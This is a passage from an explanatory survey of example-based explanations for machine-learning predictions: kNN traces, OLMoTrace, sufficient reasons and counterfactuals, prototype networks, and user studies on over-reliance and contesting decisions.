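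Different methods also produce different lists. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods that rely on gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently high, above 75%, only between methods that use the same kind of information. When the kinds differed, only pairs of text-embedding and shared-word methods exceeded 65%. A list of "influential examples" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick the method whose list supports the claim they want to make.

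Influence functions can estimate how a training example affected the model's parameters, which a kNN trace leaves out. They cannot give a complete list of what a prediction used, because almost every training example has some influence on a network and each score is only an approximation. They also don't apply directly to a plain kNN vote, because its output jumps from one label to another and so has no useful gradient.

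### Matching a model's output to its training text

OLMoTrace, a tool for the OLMo family of language models, searches a model's entire training data for wording identical to that in its response (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). For the largest OLMo model, that data is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response because it uses an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that starts there.

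The program first finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those that are longest and contain the rarest words, up to one for every 20 tokens, or 23 for an average response of 458 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the prompt and the response.

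Liu and colleagues write that OLMoTrace retrieves all matches in the training data, but because of these steps a user may see only a fraction of them. The display is a shortened list, like those in Case II, except that the model didn't look up any of the documents when it wrote the response.

OLMoTrace can show that certain words occur in the training data, and anyone can confirm this by opening the matching document. This helps users check whether a phrase that seems original is new. OLMoTrace cannot show that the document caused the model to produce those words, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume it did. They also warn against treating a match as evidence that a statement is true, since the document may be wrong or may mean something different in context.

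The lack of a match doesn't rule out a source either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes tests on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On fragments of more than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share, so the original program no longer ranks first, even though the rest of the code is the same.

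## Do the listed examples show why they count as similar?

The lender's applicants have only two features, so anyone can see how a stored application resembles a new one. With 200 features, a reader of the trace would face hundreds of small differences and couldn't tell which of them had made a record a neighbour. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the common view that kNN explains itself. It describes a list of neighbours as an explanation from the "data perspective", and argues that such a list can be impractical when records have hundreds or thousands of features of unknown importance. Its alternative, the "feature perspective", is to start from the new case and explain how its feature values affect its label.

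### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values in the new case that guarantees its label, whatever the remaining values are. A counterfactual explanation is a case that gets a different label. The nearest one is the most useful, because it shows the smallest change that would alter the decision.

In an example by Barceló and colleagues, the store holds all eight possible three-bit records. The records 011, 101 and 111 are positive and the other five are negative. The new case is 000 and k is 1, so the trace contains only the nearest record, which is also 000. This trace is complete, but it does not show which bits matter.

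The third bit alone is a sufficient reason, because all four records that end in 0 are negative. The first two bits together are another, because 000 and 001 are both negative. Neither of those two bits is enough by itself, because the positive record 011 has the same first bit as the new case and the positive record 101 has the same second bit. Both sufficient reasons are minimal, meaning that removing any bit would make them insufficient. Only the third bit is a minimum sufficient reason, meaning one with the fewest possible bits.

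The nearest counterfactuals to 000 are 011 and 101, each two changes away. Changing only the third bit gives 001, which is still negative. A feature's value can therefore guarantee a label even when changing that feature alone would leave the label the same. Someone who learned only that the third bit was decisive might expect changing it to change the label.

The loan example shows how much a trace can leave out, even with two features. With k = 3 and a plain vote, the lender refuses the applicant at (3, 3) because of A, B and C. If the amount requested stays at 3, the refusals B and C are closer than the approval D at every possible income, so at most one of the three votes can be for approval. The amount alone is therefore sufficient for the refusal, and a higher income would not change the decision.

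In the nearest counterfactual, the applicant asks for slightly more than 3.5, which makes D closer than C. The trace changes to A, B and D, and the lender approves the loan. An applicant could reverse a refusal by asking for more money, which makes no sense as a lending policy. Few people would discover this from the names and labels of A, B and C.

### Turning a 4 into a 9

Barceló and colleagues also give an example with black-and-white images of handwritten 4s and 9s, each with 784 pixels. With k = 1, the classifier correctly labelled a test image as a 4 because its nearest neighbour was a stored 4. A reader shown only that neighbour would have to compare all 784 pixels. Changing 13 pixels in the test image was enough to make the classifier label it a 9, and those pixels matched important differences in the shapes of the two digits.

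The number 13 also shows how close the decision was. Each changed pixel can bring the image one pixel closer to a stored 9 and move it one pixel further from the original nearest 4, so the 9 that became nearest was originally at most 26 pixels further away than that 4.

The definition only requires the changed image to be closer to a stored 9 than to any stored 4, though. The image doesn't have to look like a 9 to a person, so 13 scattered specks could have the same effect. The changed pixels made sense in this example, but one image doesn't show how often they would.

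### How hard these explanations are to compute

Tracing a prediction to its training examples takes no extra computation, but explaining it in terms of features can take a lot. To confirm a sufficient reason, a program has to check that no possible case with the chosen feature values has a different label. Barceló and colleagues worked out which of these explanation problems are tractable, meaning that for a given k, computing time grows only as a fixed power of the amount of data. For the others, marked as hard in the table below, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

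| Problem | Straight-line distance | Sum of the differences | Number of differing bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason, or find a minimal one | Tractable | Tractable for k = 1, hard for k of 3 or more | Tractable for k = 1, hard for k of 3 or more |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Find the nearest counterfactual | Tractable | Hard | Hard |

The check for k = 1 is simple when the distance is a sum of differences or a count of differing bits. The program takes each stored record with the other label, replaces the chosen features with the values from the new case, and classifies the result. If none of the altered records gets the other label, the chosen features are a sufficient reason. To test the third bit of 000, for example, the program changes the positive records 011, 101 and 111 to 010, 100 and 110. It classifies all three as negative, so the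 third bit alone is a sufficient reason.

To find a minimal sufficient reason, the program starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. The result can depend on the order. For 000, trying to drop the first bit first leaves only the third bit, while trying the third bit first leaves the other two. Finding the smallest set over all orders is hard even for k = 1.

With k = 3, copying one record with the other label is no longer enough to change the prediction, because two of the three nearest records must have that label. A case close enough to two such records may have to combine features from both, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

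Straight-line distance is easier because the points equally far from two records form a flat boundary. The cases with a given label therefore fill regions with flat sides, and standard methods can quickly find the point in each region nearest to the new case. But the number of regions rises steeply with k. With 1,000 records, half of each label, the method in the paper must examine about 500 regions when k is 1 and about 2.6 trillion when k is 5, so the problem is then tractable only in theory. Barceló and colleagues also prove that, under widely believed assumptions, no method for finding counterfactuals can avoid such growth as k increases.

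When the distance is a sum of differences, the nearest counterfactual is hard to find even with k = 1 and only two stored records. Changing a feature adds to the distance moved and shifts the comparison towards the other record by some amount. Finding the set of changes that shifts the comparison far enough with the least total distance is a version of the knapsack problem, a well-known hard problem. One can solve it by hand with two features, as in the loan example, but it becomes difficult with many.

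Hard problems can still be manageable at moderate sizes. Barceló and colleagues ran general-purpose solvers on a laptop, using handwritten digits and random bits as data, and report times of under two minutes for hundreds of features and thousands of records, although their discussion of the results mentions only up to a thousand records. All these tests used k = 1, so they provide little evidence about the votes of three, five or ten neighbours that most of the systems in earlier sections use. The theory also covers only plain votes between two labels.

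### Embeddings have no named features

The feature perspective assumes that a reader can interpret the features. In a vote over embeddings, a sufficient reason might consist of the 17th, 203rd and 511th numbers in a list of 1,024, which would mean nothing to a reader. A program could look for changes to the original pixels instead, but the fast methods for straight-line distance depend on flat boundaries, and the encoder bends them. Card and colleagues acknowledge that, although their classifier's weights on the training examples can be inspected, it is still difficult to explain why a particular case produces them.

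In an experiment by Dong and colleagues, the neighbours of a photograph of a blue car changed from layer to layer. Some neighbours from the deepest layers looked quite unlike the car and shared little with it except wheels. This shows that the network has no single measure of similarity that a list of neighbours could explain. The builder usually chooses a layer for its accuracy, and that choice also determines what counts as similar.

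Looking for properties the neighbours share is an unreliable way to learn what a layer responds to. For the car, six of the ten neighbours from layer 14 were blue, and Dong and colleagues concluded that colour mattered but less than structure. For a photograph of a cat, they pointed to the triangular ears in all ten neighbours. But almost all cats have triangular ears, so the neighbours may share them only because they are cats. A better test would change the colour of the car, or the shape of the cat's ears, and repeat the search to see whether the list changes.

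### Sufficient reasons inside the embedding

Soria and colleagues adapted sufficient reasons to prototype networks by using similarity scores in place of pixels. They illustrate the idea with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins by five prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity in the photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
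| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying and adding gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. If the display has room for one match, it shows the royal's beak. Suppose another photograph has the same scores except for a 6 for the emperor's beak and a 7 for the neck patch. The totals are then 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts an emperor penguin. The royal's beak is still the strongest match, so the display shows the same explanation for both predictions.

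Showing the two strongest matches solves the problem here. If the royal's beak scores 8, the neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores above 3, then royal still scores 95 against emperor's 81 in the worst case, so these two matches are enough to guarantee the answer. The neck patch is evidence for emperor, so a display limited to supporting evidence would have left it out.

Real networks needed far more matches. Soria and colleagues added matches from strongest to weakest until the prediction was certain, which took an average of 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for car models, 41 for CIFAR-10 and 239 for birds. ProtoPNet usually displays about ten. Wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones, averaging 352 versus 217 for birds, so a long list may be a sign that the prediction is wrong. Few people would read a list that long, though, and the researchers concede that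 explanations of this size are arguably not interpretable.

Geometry can sometimes shorten the list, because one reported distance limits many others. If part of an image is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the part must be between 4 and 6 from the second. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average list from 41 distances to about 9. It failed badly on birds, where the list averaged more than 10,000 distances, each between one part of the image and one prototype. For wrong predictions on birds, the list had to include all 98,000.

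These limits apply to true distances, but many newer networks compare the directions of embeddings using cosine similarity, which does not obey the same rule. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) derives equivalent limits for cosine similarity. If a part has a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype, and that prototype has a similarity of 0.2 to another, then the part's similarity to the second prototype must lie between about −0.25 and 0.61. These guarantees are exact, but they are calculated from the similarity scores and do not show what in the image produced those scores.

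### Splitting a similarity score between two inputs

Some researchers try to explain the similarity score itself by dividing it among the parts of the two inputs. Ordinary feature attribution, which gives each feature of one input a share of the score, does not work well here. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out that the score multiplies two embeddings together, so the effect of a feature in one input depends on what is in the other.

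Suppose an embedding has two numbers and is the sum of contributions from the parts of a photograph. In a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, the animal contributes (2, 0) and the sky contributes (0, 3). In a stored photograph of a parachute, the parachute contributes (0.5, 0) and the sky contributes (0, 3). If we multiply the embeddings number by number and add the results, the similarity is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 3 = 10. The two skies together account for 9 of the 10. Crediting only the sky in the ibex photograph would be misleading, because it would have added nothing if the parachute photograph had no sky.

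In a real encoder, the layers mix the parts, so one cannot read off their contributions. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) describes a method for encoders that process two texts separately before comparing them. The method moves each input in small steps from an uninformative reference to the real text, measures how each feature changes the embedding along the way, and combines the results for the two texts into a table with one entry for every pair of features. The entries add up to the similarity score, apart from a small, measurable error. In one example with 500 steps, the score was 0.82 and the error was 0.001. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) extends the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, so that it can link a word to a region of a picture.

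If the error is small, the table accounts for the whole score, but how it divides the score depends on the reference. If the reference is a black image and the features are pixels, a pixel that is already black gets no credit, even if it is part of a black bird. The tables are also large. Comparing two 20-word sentences produces 400 entries, so five neighbours would produce 2,000. Each table explains only one score, but a neighbour's place on the list also depends on the scores of the records ranked below it.

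### Matching parts that decide the vote

Boxes drawn around matching regions are easier to read. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that use such matches to make the prediction. Both first run a normal search for the 50 nearest training images. They then divide each image into 49 patches and re-rank the 50 by their five best patch matches with the input image. The prediction is the most common label among the top 20. The user sees up to five of these images with the matching patches marked.

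The researchers give a real example much like the one above. A plain kNN vote labelled an ibex as a parachute because the stored parachutes had similar clouds and blue sky. CHM-Corr matched mostly parts of the animal and got it right. Overall, though, matching patches changed accuracy only a little:

| Test images | ResNet-50 network | Plain kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 76.1% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.4% |
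| Sketches | 24.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% | 25.6% |
| Photographs with a patch designed to look like a toaster to the network | 55.0% | 59.3% | 59.4% | 59.9% |
| Birds | 85.8% | 85.5% | 85.0% | 83.3% |

Most of the improvement on the toaster images came from the kNN vote itself. The patches added at most 0.6 percentage points on those images and reduced accuracy on birds.

The boxes are more faithful than an explanation added after the prediction, because the five boxed pairs supply the score that ranks each image. But they omit part of the computation. The first search compared whole images, and an image outside the top 50 could not vote, however well its parts matched. The display also shows only neighbours with the predicted label. Users see that label's share of the vote as a confidence score, but they don't see any of the 20 voting neighbours that had other labels. Each patch embedding comes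 from a late layer of the network and can include information from pixels far outside its box, so a match between two boxed heads may depend partly on what surrounds them.

The matches also need not be ones an expert would choose. Nguyen and colleagues found that CHM-Corr was slightly less accurate when it had to compare standard parts of a bird, such as the beak and the tail. Its accuracy was 81.5% with five parts and 82.3% with 15, compared with 83.3% when it chose its own patches, which could include background. The freely chosen patches also show when the program relied on something other than those parts.

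### Boxes added after the prediction

*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) describes a program that adds boxes to the explanations of an ordinary network without changing its predictions. The program finds the region of the new image that most supports the prediction. It then searches the 50 nearest training images for the region with the most similar embedding, ignoring regions that mattered little to the classification of those images. In one example, the network had labelled a photograph of a zebra "fence", and the program matched parts of the photograph to blue backgrounds and grass in training photographs of fences. A developer could learn that the network associates fences with their usual surroundings.

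Kenny and colleagues tested the selected regions in the new image by covering them, or by covering everything else, and measuring how the network's score changed. Overall, the selected regions mattered more than random ones. But covering them in everyday photographs had little effect, and some methods of selecting regions did worse than chance. They suggest that the network may still have recognized the object from other objects in the picture or from the outline of the covered area, in which case a covering test can make a relevant region look unimportant.

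Their second test covered the important regions in the training images and then trained the network further. On birds, accuracy fell to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they covered random regions. On everyday photographs, accuracy was 65.7% with important regions covered and 68.4% with random regions covered, even though they had covered about two-thirds of each image on average. The researchers advise some caution because the test measures retrained networks.

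The results support the claim that the selected regions contain useful information, but not the stronger claim that a box shows where the network learned the feature behind a particular prediction. Hundreds of other training images may contain the same feature, and the network might have made the same prediction without training on the image shown.

A box also shows where two images match but not what makes them match. Two marked wings could match in colour, pattern or shape, or in something people can barely see, such as the JPEG compression that misled ProtoPNet. In that case, the reader would draw the wrong conclusion even if the boxes were in the right place.

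## Do people judge predictions better when they see the examples?

Even an exact list of the training examples behind a prediction may not help people notice when the prediction is wrong. Researchers have tested whether examples help by showing people predictions with and without them, but they have measured different outcomes. Some ask whether people like an explanation, find it fair or trust the system more. Others test whether people can predict the system's answers or make more accurate decisions with its help. An explanation that does well on one of these outcomes often does badly on another.

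### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose an AI system is right in a share p of cases. A person who sees its predictions makes the right decision in a share a of those cases and in a share b of the cases where the AI is wrong. Then

accuracy of the joint decision = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person accepts 90% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. The person decides 82 cases correctly, by accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 10 wrong ones. If an explanation makes the person more trusting, so that they accept 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, they decide only 76 + 2 = 78 cases correctly, even though they would report more trust on a questionnaire.

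Over-reliance means accepting an AI's wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting its right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, lists both as measures separate from accuracy. They can change even when accuracy does not. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), an experiment with written explanations, people followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

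Examples can persuade people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study from 2000 in which Herlocker and colleagues tested 21 ways to explain a film recommendation. People said they were most likely to see the film when the explanation was based on nearest neighbours. That is a success for a film service, but it doesn't show that people chose better films.

### Photographs of food

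*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two experiments in which people saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four photographs of supposedly similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw both types.

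In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation, but 62% of them preferred the AI that showed examples.

In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. The 18 who had no AI were right 46% of the time, the 19 who saw only its recommendations were right 68% of the time, and the 65 who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time. Those 65 people gave these results:

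| | Example photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

This time 63% preferred the ingredient lists, which they also trusted more, even though the lists made them worse at catching errors. A designer who relied on the trust ratings would have chosen the explanation that led to more over-reliance.

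People did much better with examples than with lists when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy was nearly the same. By the formula above, they were right about 74% of the time with examples and 73% with lists. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, they would do better with lists once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. This threshold is very rough because the three-point difference when the AI was right was not statistically significant. People with explanations also did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

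The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud during the same task. Many said examples made errors easier to spot, but they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples. Some had not noticed that the new meal differed from the four in the examples.

### Two similar people and what the AI said about them

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked half of their 26 participants to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half to guess a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with an AI's predictions. Eight of these predictions came with a feature-based explanation, and eight came with the two nearest training examples, each showing the true answer and the AI's prediction.

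| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Person with AI and feature-based explanation | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with AI and two examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| AI alone, on the cases shown | 62.5% | 62.5% |

People did better with examples than they or the AI did alone, which is rare in such studies. Copying the examples' true answers would have given only 63% and 60% accuracy, so people must have reasoned about them. Chen and colleagues treat the figures as exploratory because the study was small, and many participants were experts in machine learning. No group saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so some of the gain over working alone may come from the predictions themselves.

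The published counts show where the examples helped. Across both tasks, people who saw examples made 78 decisions in which the AI was wrong:

| The AI's predictions for the two examples | Decisions | Person was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |

When the AI had also been wrong about two similar people, participants nearly always rejected its answer. Otherwise, they usually made a mistake. In this study, whenever the AI was wrong about both examples, its answer for the new case was also wrong.

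A trace from a kNN vote would rarely include this warning. It lists each stored record's label but not what the classifier would have predicted for that record, and most of those labels match the prediction because they determined it. A builder could add the warning by classifying each listed record from its own neighbours and marking the ones the classifier gets wrong. None of the experiments described here tested this.

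The gain over the AI alone also depended on how Chen and colleagues chose the cases. They deliberately included many errors, so the AI was right on only 62.5% of the cases shown, compared with its normal 80.8% on income and 75.4% on professions. If people had accepted and rejected its answers at the same rates in the normal mix of cases, their accuracy with examples would have been about 80.7% and 75.8%, almost the same as the AI's own. That would still have been better than their accuracy with feature-based explanations, which would have been about 73% in both tasks.

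Preferences were again a poor guide to which explanations helped people decide. Eleven people preferred feature-based explanations, ten preferred examples, and five had no preference. Of the eleven who preferred features, seven made better decisions with examples.

Kenny and colleagues later gave the income task to 14 language models to see whether they could stand in for human participants. Only four ranked the three conditions exactly as the people had. But in the human ranking, working alone beat feature-based explanations by only half a point among 13 people, so a model that reversed those two was hardly wrong. The follow-up is evidence about language models and doesn't strengthen the original result.

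### Which examples to show

Larger experiments have been less favourable. In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and 561 predicted which trees grew in a piece of forest. Each person made 32 decisions and saw either no explanation or one of four types, including nearest neighbours. The effects differed greatly between the two tasks, which Wang and Yin attribute to how much people already knew about each subject. According to Chen and colleagues, the study found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature-based explanations did.

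Chen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Wang and Yin's because the two studies chose examples differently. Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had classified correctly, always one from the predicted class and one from another, so their participants could not learn that the model had failed on similar cases. This explanation fits the counts above, but nobody has compared the two ways of choosing examples in a single experiment.

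The nearest examples may not be the most useful. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tested 98 people on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were not expected to know. A network had classified 36 digits, half of them wrongly. For each digit, participants saw three training images from the predicted class and rated whether the prediction was correct. One group saw the images the network treated as closest to the new digit. The other group saw images typical of the class, which matched its average shape in the regions that most influenced the network.

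| | Nearest images | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Rating of wrong predictions, out of 5 (lower is better) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right predictions, out of 5 | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

When the network mistakes an odd-looking digit for a 4, the nearest stored 4s are often odd in the same way, so the match looks convincing. Typical 4s make the mistake easier to see. One group made better judgements, but trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group saw examples, so the experiment shows which images were better but not whether either kind helped.

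The published formula for choosing typical images compares each candidate with the average of its class and does not use the new digit. Unless the program first narrows the candidates to images near the new digit, it shows the same three images for every digit it classifies as a 4. The better explanation may therefore have been a fixed set of reference pictures, much like the central members of a cluster in L-means. A kNN system could show such pictures beside the trace, but replacing the trace with them would make the explanation post hoc.

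A program can also show a borderline example. To explain why someone is over the alcohol limit after six drinks, it could show a similar person who was over it after five. Nugent and Cunningham attribute this idea to Doyle and colleagues, who argued that cases between the new one and the decision boundary are more convincing than the nearest case. In a later test, people preferred such examples for decisions about admitting patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not for two simpler tasks.

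### The nearest record of the other class

A program can also show the most similar stored record with a different label, called the nearest unlike neighbour. The lender who refuses the applicant at (3, 3) by two votes to one could show B, the nearest refusal, beside A, the nearest approval. A is at distance 1 and B at distance 2, so the applicant would see that the decision was debatable. Unlike a constructed counterfactual, A is a real applicant whose loan the lender approved.

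In *Cases are King* (2023), Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested how people react to explanations that show stored examples. They recruited 110 people and analysed the answers of the 89 who completed all 12 trials correctly. In each trial, a program predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, using the most similar drinker among 85 stored examples. It then showed one of four displays: that drinker alone, the same drinker with a table of similarities and differences, the same information in sentences, or the nearest drinker over the limit beside the nearest one under it. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

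The second drinker lowered ratings of convincingness and trust by about 0.3 points each compared with the nearest drinker alone, although the researchers had expected it to help by showing how far the first comparison applies. It also lowered ratings of how well the explanation helped people assess the system, but this drop was significant only after the researchers controlled for errors and for how similar the drinkers were. The table and the sentences made no significant difference compared with the nearest drinker alone.

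Lower ratings may not be a bad result here, because about half of the 12 predictions were wrong and nobody told the participants which ones. The second drinker was useful if it made people doubt mainly the wrong predictions, but not if it made them doubt all predictions equally. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities because it measured only ratings, not decisions that could be scored. Gates and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues that found roughly the effect a useful warning should have. A record of the other class was useful when people thought a recommendation was wrong but had little effect overall.

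### The case against case-based explanation

Dodge argues that designers should avoid explaining predictions by similar cases unless the classifier is a kNN or something like it, and notes that some of the objections may apply even then.

The first objection is that people seem to dislike explanations based on similar cases. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on how fair people find automated decisions, such as those on loans and insurance. One explanation described a similar customer. The others listed the influence of each input, the changes that would alter the decision, or statistics for groups of people. Participants shown the similar customer tended to find decisions less appropriate and the process less fair, mostly when they could compare several styles of explanation. Dodge and others (2019) obtained the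 same result with predictions of reoffending, where people judged the case-based explanation the least fair of the four.

Those judgements may have been reasonable. One participant objected that the program had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. That is a good reason to doubt the prediction, and the explanation revealed it. An early study, *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003), found the opposite preference in the blood-alcohol task, where less was at stake for the person concerned. People were more convinced by a similar case than by a rule. Both findings show what people accept, but not whether they decided correctly.

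Dodge's second objection is that distance has no fixed meaning. A small difference between cases can change the decision near the boundary between two classes but never matters far from it. The data may also lack important features. Two drivers with the same mileage and experience may seem close only because the data leave out how much each drinks. With kNN, though, the objection applies as much to the prediction as to the explanation, since the vote uses the same distances.

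The third objection is that similar cases are weak evidence for a strong claim. If six of ten identical defendants reoffended, that describes the data but does not justify treating the next defendant as a reoffender. Dodge also cites a 2021 experiment in which examples persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong, without improving their performance. Rule-based explanations had the same effect, so this result counts against both types. The last objection is practical, since the training data must still be available and the operator must be allowed to show them.

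### Would faithful examples do better?

Su and colleagues reply that none of the case-based systems that did badly in these comparisons gave faithful explanations. They name the studies by Binns, by Dodge, and by Wang and Yin.

This reply is not enough, because participants can't see whether an explanation is faithful. Someone who reads about a similar driver can't tell whether the classifier used that driver's record to make the prediction or a separate program found it afterwards. If the text on the screen is the same in both cases, people have no reason to react differently. Telling them that these records decided the case might change their reaction, but the change would then come from the statement, and a dishonest operator could make the same statement about any list of records.

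Faithfulness can still change what users see. In the 2019 study, the identical people sometimes contradicted the prediction. That cannot happen when the prediction is decided by their majority vote, so a faithful system might have been rated as fairer. But the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that people catch errors precisely when similar cases contradict the AI. A faithful list could therefore be more convincing but less useful for catching errors.

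The reply also undermines the evidence in favour of examples, because results from unfaithful examples would have to be excluded whether they are good or bad. Su and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues among the studies that show benefits for users, but in that study a random forest made the predictions and a separate search found the neighbours. The meals experiment used a simulated AI, and the Kannada digits experiment used a network with a post hoc search. Of the experiments described here, the one by Gates and colleagues most clearly tested a real trace, since the drinker on the screen had determined the prediction. People rated it fairly well, but the study did not measure whether they made better decisions. Su and colleagues acknowledge that only user studies can show how much such explanations improve what people do.

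### When examples help

The clearest successes involved material that people could judge for themselves. Most people can tell churros from sweet potato fries. The biographies were also familiar material, and some participants learned from the examples what to look for. One noticed that both examples were biographies of professors that mentioned prestigious art venues, as the new biography did, and correctly rejected the AI's answer of "teacher".

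Nugent and Cunningham warn that a novice may not see why a retrieved case is relevant, because the similarity measure can contain expert knowledge that the novice lacks. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the five people who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% correct with examples. They would have been right on 62.5% of the cases if they had accepted all the AI's answers, so they were still not good judges of when to overrule it.

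The successful displays were also short, with two people or four photographs. The right number depends on how long each example takes to read. Su and colleagues suggest that three to five social media posts may be manageable, while a single scientific paper may be too much. So a vote of five is a reasonable basis for explaining a decision about a comment, but for a decision about a long medical history, even one neighbour may need a summary of how the two patients differ.

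## What can be done with a trace, and whom can it harm?

Someone who knows which stored records determined a prediction can dispute or correct them, and the people described in those records can ask for their removal. The distances in a trace can also show that a new case resembles nothing in the store. But a trace exposes other people's data, and anyone who adds a few false records to the store can control predictions for similar cases.

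### Contesting a decision

Su and colleagues tested how well a trace supports a challenge. For each test input, they looked for a set of training records whose removal would change the prediction. For a kNN vote, the search takes four steps:

1. Rank all the stored records by their distance from the new case.
2. Keep only those with the predicted label as candidates for removal.
3. Remove the closest candidate and recount the vote among the k nearest records that remain.
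4. Repeat the third step until the prediction changes.

For the loan applicant at (3, 3), with k = 3, the candidates are the refusals B, C and E. Removing either B or C alone changes the decision to approval, so the set is not unique.

Su and colleagues applied the search to three classifiers that use DeBERTa's embeddings. They compared it with two earlier methods that estimate how removing training records affects a logistic regression. The "share changed" is the percentage of all test inputs for which a method proposed a set of records whose removal changed the prediction. The medians cover only those inputs.

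| Classifier and search | ToxiGen: share changed | ToxiGen: median records | e-SNLI: share changed | e-SNLI: median records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, k = 5 | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| L-means | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Decision tree | 12.02% | 24 | 3.23% | 89 |
| Logistic regression, faster influence method | 27.13% | 51 | 0.39% | 76,446.5 |
| Logistic regression, slower influence method | 26.49% | 33 | 0.11% | 2 |

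The search reaches 100% for kNN because it can keep removing records with the predicted label until none are left, and the classifier then can't predict that label. It also recounts the vote after each removal, so every set it returns has already been shown to change the prediction. On e-SNLI the search takes less than a second per case, because kNN needs no retraining. The decision-tree search does badly because it considers only the records in one leaf.

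Su and colleagues do not guarantee that their sets are the smallest possible, but for a plain vote they are. With two labels and k = 5, the prediction changes once three of the five nearest remaining records have the other label. This requires removing all but two of the predicted-label records that are closer than the third record with the other label, and removing fewer records cannot change the prediction. A set of 211 therefore means that 213 records with the predicted label were closer than the third record with the other label.

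The comparison with the influence methods is less informative than it appears, because those methods were used on a different classifier. On ToxiGen, the faster one returned a set for 27.45% of inputs, and nearly all of those sets worked. Su and colleagues suspect that the imbalance between toxic and harmless statements limited its performance. On e-SNLI, it returned a set for 89.83% of inputs, but almost none worked, probably because the method was designed for two labels and e-SNLI has three. When Su and colleagues repeated the method's original study on the same five datasets, all with two labels, it succeeded on between 7.47% and 89.50% of inputs.

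None of these searches retrained the encoder, so the results apply only to the vote.

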